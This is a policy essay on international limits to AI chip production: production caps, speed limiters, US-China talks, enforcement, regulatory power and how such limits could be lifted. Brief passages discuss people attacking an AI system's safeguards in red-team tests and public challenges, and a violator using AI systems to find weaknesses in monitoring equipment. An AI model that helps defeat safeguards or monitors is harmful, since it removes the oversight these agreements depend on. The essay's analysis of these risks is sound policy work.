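A freeze that kept the ratio at seven would leave China relatively better off than no deal in only one of these four cases, the one with strict controls and slow growth in Chinese chipmaking. Any formula that improved the ratio for China would make it worse for the United States. Both governments would therefore need another reason to sign, and the most plausible one is fear of a disaster that would hurt them both.

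### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has shown that much fear in public. On 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi Jinping visited the White House, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

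Xi sounded more open at the summit, where he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump argued for unfettered development to preserve the American lead (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

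The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi asked for closer coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action. He added that American laboratories still needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the military agreement nor any limit on chips.

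Xi's statements are compatible with a hardware limit but don't commit China to anything. Many in China suspect that a slowdown would mainly protect the American lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who believe that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. They have some grounds for this belief. Rhodium Group notes that Anthropic and many other supporters of tighter chip controls favour them because they think the United States can slow down safely only if China does too.

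In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht and Singer expect China's position to be less fixed than it sounds. Singer thinks it could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until then, narrower agreements are more likely. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), Campbell thinks the U.S. and China may be able to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two countries agree on what counts as an urgent safety concern and share research.

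Such steps could build trust, but slow talks would delay the limit and make it less effective. In one run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delayed fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping that growth at the start of 2029 delayed automated coding by only about a year.

### The countries that supply the chips

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would all have to help enforce a production cap, or at least not resist it. None of them appears to have endorsed one. All four have restricted some technology sales to China, mostly under American pressure, but that is much easier than limiting sales to everyone.

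The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China and has required licences for some older types of machine since 2023. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that year. It also makes most of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that fabs use to print circuits. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in 2025. South Korea is in a more awkward position because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China and need American permission to bring in new equipment.

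A cap on chip production would affect Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan differently. If governments froze production and issued permits for free, TSMC and the Korean memory makers might profit from the scarcity, but ASML and Japan's equipment makers would lose orders. The Netherlands and Japan therefore have more reason to resist a freeze. All four countries would lose heavily if production were halted.

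Many Taiwanese believe that other countries would help defend the island partly because they need its chips. A deal between Washington and Beijing could shrink or move Taiwan's chip industry without giving Taiwan a say. Xi raised Taiwan's status at the Shenzhen meeting, and according to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan might reasonably fear that the two leaders would trade its interests for an agreement on AI.

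The United States could pressure all four. It already claims authority over many foreign-made chips because fabs make them with American technology. But coerced governments are unlikely to inspect enthusiastically, so sharing the permit revenue with them might work better.

### Threatening to throttle China's chip supply

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China, so that China would prefer a mutual slowdown.

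Rhodium Group's estimates show how this could work. If American policy is loose and Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, China can expect to be behind by a factor of five in 2030, which is better for it than a freeze that holds the gap at seven. If China expects strict American controls, it can expect to be behind by a factor of 17, and the freeze looks attractive. An agreement that gave China a larger share of new chips would be more attractive still, and would also address the complaint about permanent second place.

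The threat may be weaker than it appears from those numbers. If effective compute grows 18-fold a year and Chinese companies can use the latest algorithms, the difference between a 7-fold and a 17-fold gap equals only about four months of AI progress. Chinese companies would also have fewer chips for serving customers, which might matter more to their government than falling a few more months behind.

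China also doesn't seem very interested in the chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip available to China under licence and that China had ordered few of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably more valuable as leverage. RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, reported that Beijing had insisted on including HBM in any trade deal. But most HBM comes from South Korea, so the United States would need Korean help to withhold it.

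China can also make threats. According to RANE, China linked its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, to American chip restrictions during the 2025 trade talks. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep US policy muddled, somewhere between loose and strict controls.

A threat also works only if China believes the United States will lift the restrictions in return for a slowdown and for nothing else. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". Under Trump, the United States has used them as leverage in ordinary trade talks. If China can get chips by offering trade concessions, it has little reason to offer limits on AI.

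### Whether threats speed up Chinese chipmaking

The main objection to throttling is that it gives China a reason to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American controls introduced in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. In Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, Republican Senator Mike Rounds asked whether restrictions force China to develop its own capabilities faster than selling it second-tier chips would.

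Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, takes the opposite view in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He believes that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, that the controls are working, and that the United States would have the upper hand in a trade war.

These views can be reconciled, because China can try much harder and still fall short. For example, when Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded with a large programme to make them or buy them elsewhere. Its companies soon bought far less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but they still got most of their photoresists from Japan. For China, advanced lithography machines and HBM are probably more like photoresists, which were harder to replace.

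China was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before 2022. Its *Made in China 2025* programme dates from 2015, and Beijing now tries to do without American chips even when it could buy them. Another threat to withhold finished chips is therefore unlikely to speed up this effort much. A threat to cut off memory and chipmaking machines would hurt China more, but would also give it a stronger reason to replace them.

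The timing of an agreement matters most. Throttling could make an agreement attractive in the next few years, while Chinese chipmakers still struggle to expand. If they succeed in expanding, the gap in 2030 will be only about five even under strict controls, and China would lose by agreeing to freeze it at seven. Inspectors would also have to cover a large second supply chain.

### American politics

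More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

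*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers want the government involved because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals and can't prove to them that it has slowed down. The statement they signed is good evidence of support for verification technology, but weak evidence of support for a production cap. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause".

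In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI went further and called for slower development. Leicht points out that the industry still has to agree on what to measure, such as model capabilities or the share of compute used for research, and on who checks it. Governments would then have to bind any company that refused to join.

Early in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much blunter measure, a moratorium on new AI data centres. He cited job losses, threats to democracy and children's mental health, and the possibility of people losing control of superintelligent AI. The bill would limit data centres in the United States rather than chips worldwide. It might still make an international limit easier to imagine, and it would show China that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies.

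There is some public support for restraint. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash against data centres around the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. But the Gallup question didn't mention higher prices for computing power or a deal with China. Voters who oppose a data centre nearby also may not mind one in another state.

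Chip companies have had more direct influence. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump in 2025 to drop a ban on selling some chips to China. Huang argued that the United States gains if China depends on American designs. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the reversal a strategic misstep. Rhodium Group also cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. The department restricted sales to Megaspeed in November 2026.

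Chipmakers might not oppose every kind of limit, though, since a freeze with free permits could raise their profits. Their lobbyists might therefore accept a cap but press for a high baseline and free permits.

Trump's main objection to limits is that the United States would lose its lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said the same about a moratorium. The argument is convincing against a limit that the United States adopts alone, because Chinese developers could catch up in about a year. It is much weaker against a worldwide freeze based on present shares, which would preserve a sevenfold American advantage in compute. But Trump also objects to global regulation itself, and a favourable quota would not remove that objection.

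Even a willing US president could not easily promise that the agreement would last. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually end them. China would have to consider that the United States might leave after China had limited its own industry for two years.

### Punishing a violation

If a government broke the agreement, openly or in secret, the other members could make extra chips themselves or cut off its trade in chips and equipment, much as the Montreal Protocol's members did with CFCs.

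Those responses might be enough under a production cap, because a country that broke the cap would gain slowly. If production were frozen for three years and divided among countries according to their present shares, the United States would then have 107 million H100-equivalents and a yearly quota of 24 million. If it made double its quota in the fourth year, it would end that year with 155 million instead of 131 million. If effective compute grows 18-fold a year, the extra chips would be equal to about three weeks of AI progress. Other countries would have time to notice and respond, although China could not match the increase without many more advanced fabs.

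Plan A needs a far more drastic threat, because its much larger stock of chips could make an intelligence explosion very fast. Nearly all of each country's data centres would be in places where the other could destroy them. In his post for Forethought, Davidson questions whether a government could detect a violation in time, and whether it would be able and willing to destroy the violator's compute quickly enough.

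Detection could fail because a violator would attack the monitoring equipment first, perhaps using millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to look for weaknesses. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because defenders need the same research to fix the flaws.

Speed would matter just as much. A country planning a violation could disrupt the other side's military operations and fly in troops to guard its own data centres. To make this harder, Davidson would ban each country from keeping forces near its own data centres or the country that hosts them. For the United States, that would mean keeping its military well away from Mongolia.

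Davidson worries most about whether governments would be willing to go through with the destruction. A violator with working fabs and robots could soon rebuild its data centres, so Plan A would also put fabs and robots in zones that the other side could destroy. By the late 2030s, fabs and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls, and Davidson expects the pressure against this kind of destruction to be vastly greater. Presidents would also change over the decade, and public support for the agreement could fade.

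The United States would have more reason than China to carry out the threat. Under Plan A, each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from attack, in proportion to its holdings before the deal. In 2040 China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but if the two sides destroyed each other's data centres, China would be left with a tenth as much. Carrying out the threat would therefore make China's relative position much worse, whichever side broke the deal, so the American threat is more believable. Equal reserves would fix this, but the United States would probably refuse them for the same reason it would refuse equal quotas.

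Plan A's supporters can reply that a threat does not have to be certain to work, since even a 20% chance of losing most of its economy might deter a government. This argument is persuasive if the violator expects only a modest advantage, but much less so if it expects to have superintelligence within two weeks.

### Who would control computing power

Some critics would oppose strict chip limits even if every country complied. Whoever ran the system would control a resource the whole economy uses, and a leader who wanted to stay in power could deny it to opponents. Critics fear this could help make authoritarian rule permanent, especially if a government introduced the limits while democratic institutions were weakening.

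Policing the use of AI chips would intrude on users more than tracking uranium does, which seriously weakens the comparison supporters often make between the two. Governments already track uranium closely, and inspectors can follow it to a power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity. Companies use AI chips directly for thousands of purposes, and nobody has found a reliable way to block the dangerous ones without intruding on the rest.

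Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, prefers to compare AI chip regulation to the regulation of controlled medicines. American officials inspect the factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax, and people who have nothing to do with the drug hardly notice. AI chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. Alexander guesses that the chip industry is now about in the middle of American industries in how strictly it is regulated, and that Plan A would move it to the 95th percentile. He says the critics who call the plan dystopian seem to have ignored the January 2026 export rules, which already require chip sellers to vet their customers.

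Adderall, a stimulant for attention disorders, is a closer comparison for a chip production cap than Xanax, because the US government sets a yearly production quota for its active ingredient. A shortage began in 2022, and many patients blamed the quota. Regulators replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what the quota allowed. If they were right, some companies had unused quota during the shortage. A chip cap could avoid that problem by letting companies sell unused permits.

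Alexander concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom. After 2030, it would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Futures Project expects compulsory publication and shared compute to make up for this. By 2035, it expects these measures to have produced about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, that each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the measures that spread power.

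The medicine comparison fits a production cap well, because inspectors would only have to count chips, but it fits a rate limiter poorly. A drug regulator can stop a factory's next shipment but can't disable pills people already have, whereas whoever held a limiter's keys could stop a company's chips overnight. The critics' fears therefore apply most strongly to limiters and to rules on how companies use their chips.

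An unregulated race could concentrate power too. Alexander worries that a single company might reach superintelligence first and, perhaps together with its government, gain control over much of the economy. Five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute. A cap that allocated chips in proportion to existing holdings would protect their share even if no official abused the system, while an open auction with some chips reserved for smaller buyers would reduce it.

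## Setting the duration and lifting the limit

If a chip limit protects large companies or gives officials too much power, it does more harm the longer it lasts. Governments could make it temporary by setting an end date, voting regularly on whether to renew it, ending it once certain safety conditions hold, or setting up a body to work out those conditions later.

A fixed end date is clear to everyone, but AI may be no safer when it arrives. A renewal vote lets governments consider new evidence, but it also gives companies a date to lobby around. Safety conditions would tie the limit to its purpose, but researchers don't agree on what the conditions should be. Leaving a body to set them later would postpone that disagreement, but governments would have to sign without knowing what must happen before the limit is lifted.

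### How other agreements end

Finke's July 2026 study of this question surveyed nine arms control and environmental agreements. None of them defines a measure of success that would end the agreement. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

The official durations of these nuclear arms treaties were a poor guide to how long they lasted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it shortly before it expired, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in 2026.

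Finke then graded seven ways of relaxing or ending a limit on AI, partly on whether their conditions are accurate and verifiable. An accurate condition reflects the real level of risk, even if companies try to game it. A condition is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it is met. Finke also considered how much freedom each option gives governments to withdraw, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

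| Way of ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom to leave | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
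| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The high mark for verifying incidents seems generous. Finke admits it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm, and that someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limit, but it is very hard to define. One option is to keep the limit until a capable model withstands skilled attackers. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking one system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A limit that depended on the first test might have been lifted too soon.

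Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would propose conditions for relaxing it during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

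The notice period would probably need to be longer for a production cap. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. An outsider with no advanced fabs would need years to build one, so a production cap could require a year's notice.

### How compute comes back

Finke assumes a limit on training compute, which governments can relax by raising a number. Limits on hardware end in very different ways.

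If limiters held every chip at 10% of full speed, removing them would immediately multiply usable compute by ten, or by a hundred if they held chips at 1%. The world's stock of chips triples each year, so developers would immediately gain the equivalent of about two years of growth in the first case and four in the second.

The jump would be more dangerous if factories had kept running. Suppose governments throttled the 50 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026 to 10% of their speed, fitted limiters to all new chips and let production grow 2.5-fold a year. After two years the stock would be about 340 million. Removing the limiters would then give developers almost seven times as much compute as they had before the limit.

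Lifting a production cap has no immediate effect on the stock of chips, because manufacturers still have to make them. Under a performance ceiling, designers can keep working on faster chips, and manufacturers can start making them as soon as the ceiling ends. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so the new designs could start arriving within about four months. At recent rates of improvement, they would be four times as fast after a three-year ceiling, but chips already in data centres would not get any faster.

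The table compares usable compute with its level just before governments lift the limit. The freeze and halt rows assume the limit lasts three years from the start of 2027. The ceiling row assumes the same starting stock as after a freeze, and the same number of new chips each year.

| Limit that ends | First day | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter at 10% of full speed | 10 times | 10 times, plus new chips |
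| Limiter at 1% of full speed | 100 times | 100 times, plus new chips |
| Ceiling on chip speed | No change | Up to 1.7 times |
| Freeze on production | No change | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Halt to production | No change | 1.5 times, if factories restart at their 2026 output |

The range for a freeze depends on how quickly output can grow. The lower figure is based on production staying at 33 million H100-equivalents for another year, and the higher one on production immediately growing 2.5-fold.

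### How fast factories could recover

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. Japan was fastest at 584 days, and Taiwan averaged 654. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

These figures leave out permits and planning. With both included, building a fab takes about 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, according to the engineering company Exyte in Semiconductor Digest, although one very large plant in Taiwan took only about 20. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical range of three to five years.

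TSMC is speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). It plans another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). TSMC has not kept up with demand even with experienced builders and busy suppliers, and it may lack both after a long limit.

Production could start to recover before any new fab opened, because chipmakers could switch lines from phone chips to AI chips. Packaging and memory would then limit how many AI chips they could make. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's packaging capacity more than doubled in 2024 and almost doubled again in 2025. *Measured from the feed* (2026) notes that further expansion requires new facilities that take several years to build, and that AI chips will probably use a larger share of advanced logic as they move to 3-nanometre production.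 That would leave fewer phone-chip lines to switch.

If production doubled every year after a three-year freeze, the stock would reach about 855 million H100-equivalents in the middle of 2033, rather than at the end of 2029 without the freeze. A production cap therefore delays hardware growth permanently unless fabs expand faster than they otherwise would have, whereas the delay from a chip-speed limiter disappears as soon as the limiter is removed.

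Paying more would speed up the recovery only to a point. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the cost of expanding compute quickly rises with roughly the fourth power of the rate of expansion, compared with the square for ordinary equipment. Doubling the rate would therefore multiply this cost by about 16, compared with four for ordinary equipment. This assumption fits an industry that depends on a few suppliers of very complex machines.

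Skilled workers may be harder to replace than buildings. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) found that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturers could supply more than 10^36 operations of cumulative compute by 2034. That limit is very loose, since the stock of AI chips expected at the end of 2026 would need over 600,000 years at full 16-bit speed to perform that many operations. A freeze would also keep most engineers in work, so labour shortages are unlikely to prevent a recovery afterwards. A halt could make recovery harder, because engineers would find other jobs. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion guessed that if governments dismantled the whole supply chain and dispersed its staff, rebuilding it and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

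AI itself might shorten the recovery, but perhaps not by much. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone who has spent more than three years introducing AI into fabs, guesses that very advanced AI would raise the yearly growth of advanced chip output only from 14% to about 17–18% over the next two to three years. Plan A predicts that AI and robots will build factories far faster than that.

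All of this changes if chipmakers prepare for the end of the cap. Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse will prepare during its last years. A chipmaker that knew a cap would end in 2030 could start new fabs in 2028. In the extreme case, chipmakers would build every fab they would have built without a cap. The chip stock could then grow almost tenfold in the first year, which would have much the same effect as removing a 10% limiter. Few companies would pay for that many idle fabs, but a cap with a firm end date should also limit fab construction.

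### A staged release

Governments can avoid a sudden jump in usable compute by relaxing a limit in steps. Suppose they freeze production at 33 million H100-equivalents a year from 2027, and by the start of 2030 they have limiters on every chip, old and new, holding them all at 10% of full speed. Switching off the limiters would raise usable compute from 15 million to 149 million H100-equivalents at once. Instead, they let usable compute double each year and keep production frozen until the limiters are off.

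| Start of year | Chips in place (millions) | Permitted speed | Usable compute (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 149 | 10% | 15 |
| 2031 | 182 | 16% | 30 |
| 2032 | 215 | 28% | 60 |
| 2033 | 248 | 48% | 119 |
| 2034 | 281 | 85% | 238 |
| 2035 | 314 | 100% | 314 |

Usable compute stays below its 2026 level of 50 million until 2032. Governments could use the first two years to practise inspections and safety tests, although better algorithms would already let developers train stronger models with the same compute.

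The later steps carry more risk. By Greenblatt's equation, each doubling of research compute makes algorithmic research about 1.4 times as fast. Once algorithms were again improving sixfold a year, if usable compute doubled every year, AI would progress at 86% of its pace when hardware was tripling. Governments might therefore want two years between the later steps.

If a test went badly, governments could return the limiters to the previous speed within days. They could not easily get rid of chips that factories had already made, which is a good reason to relax the limiters first and the production cap last. But new fabs take years to build, so for production to grow in 2035, governments would have to approve construction around 2032 or 2033, before they knew how the final steps would go.

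They would also need a way to decide on each step. Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for settling disagreements about what to allow. In one scene in the plan, American regulators want to ban a Chinese training method, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they reach a deal. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the current situation, and invited better ideas. With a hardware limit, governments could agree on the schedule in advance and then argue only about whether to pause it.

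### Lasting too long or ending too early

Some proposals deliberately have no end date. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping the others confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI, and would give up its right to AI infrastructure. If all chips needed licences from several countries, the remaining countries could also stop renewing the licences of a country that left. Plan A would let its pause continue until alignment was solved.

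This makes sense to people who think that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, but it doesn't suit a limit that governments have presented to the public as temporary. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two: agreements weaken over time, covert projects make progress, and building dangerous AI takes less and less hardware. A longer wait would also delay AI's help with other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

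A limit could also become permanent by accident. One of Plan A's authors imagines a world in 2040 that has adapted to life without advanced chips, where talks about restarting AI drag on without agreement. An early sign would be governments renewing the limit when the organisation responsible had not published any conditions for ending it. Another would be conditions that became stricter whenever developers were close to meeting them. Chipmakers earning higher profits, cloud companies charging higher rents and finance ministries collecting permit revenue would have reasons to prefer another extension.

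The voting rule determines whether the limit is more likely to end too early or become permanent. The United States or China could end the limit alone if renewing it required a unanimous vote, and either could keep it going alone if ending it required one. Finke's plan is closer to requiring a unanimous vote for renewal, which makes a permanent limit less likely but an early end more likely.

The risk that the limit will end early is considerable. Friedman cites a roughly 48% risk that Plan A will seriously break down within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is about 6% a year, or 28% over the five years that Finke recommends. A production cap requires less of governments than Plan A does, so it might last longer, but nobody has tested this.

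A country that planned to leave the agreement would probably show signs of it beforehand. It might report its production late, turn inspectors away or ask for ever larger exemptions. Its chipmakers might order more lithography machines than they needed to fill their quota, or finish designing chips far above the performance ceiling. Other members would have far less time to respond under a limiter than under a production cap, because a country that had learned to disable the limiter could have ten times as much compute the next day.
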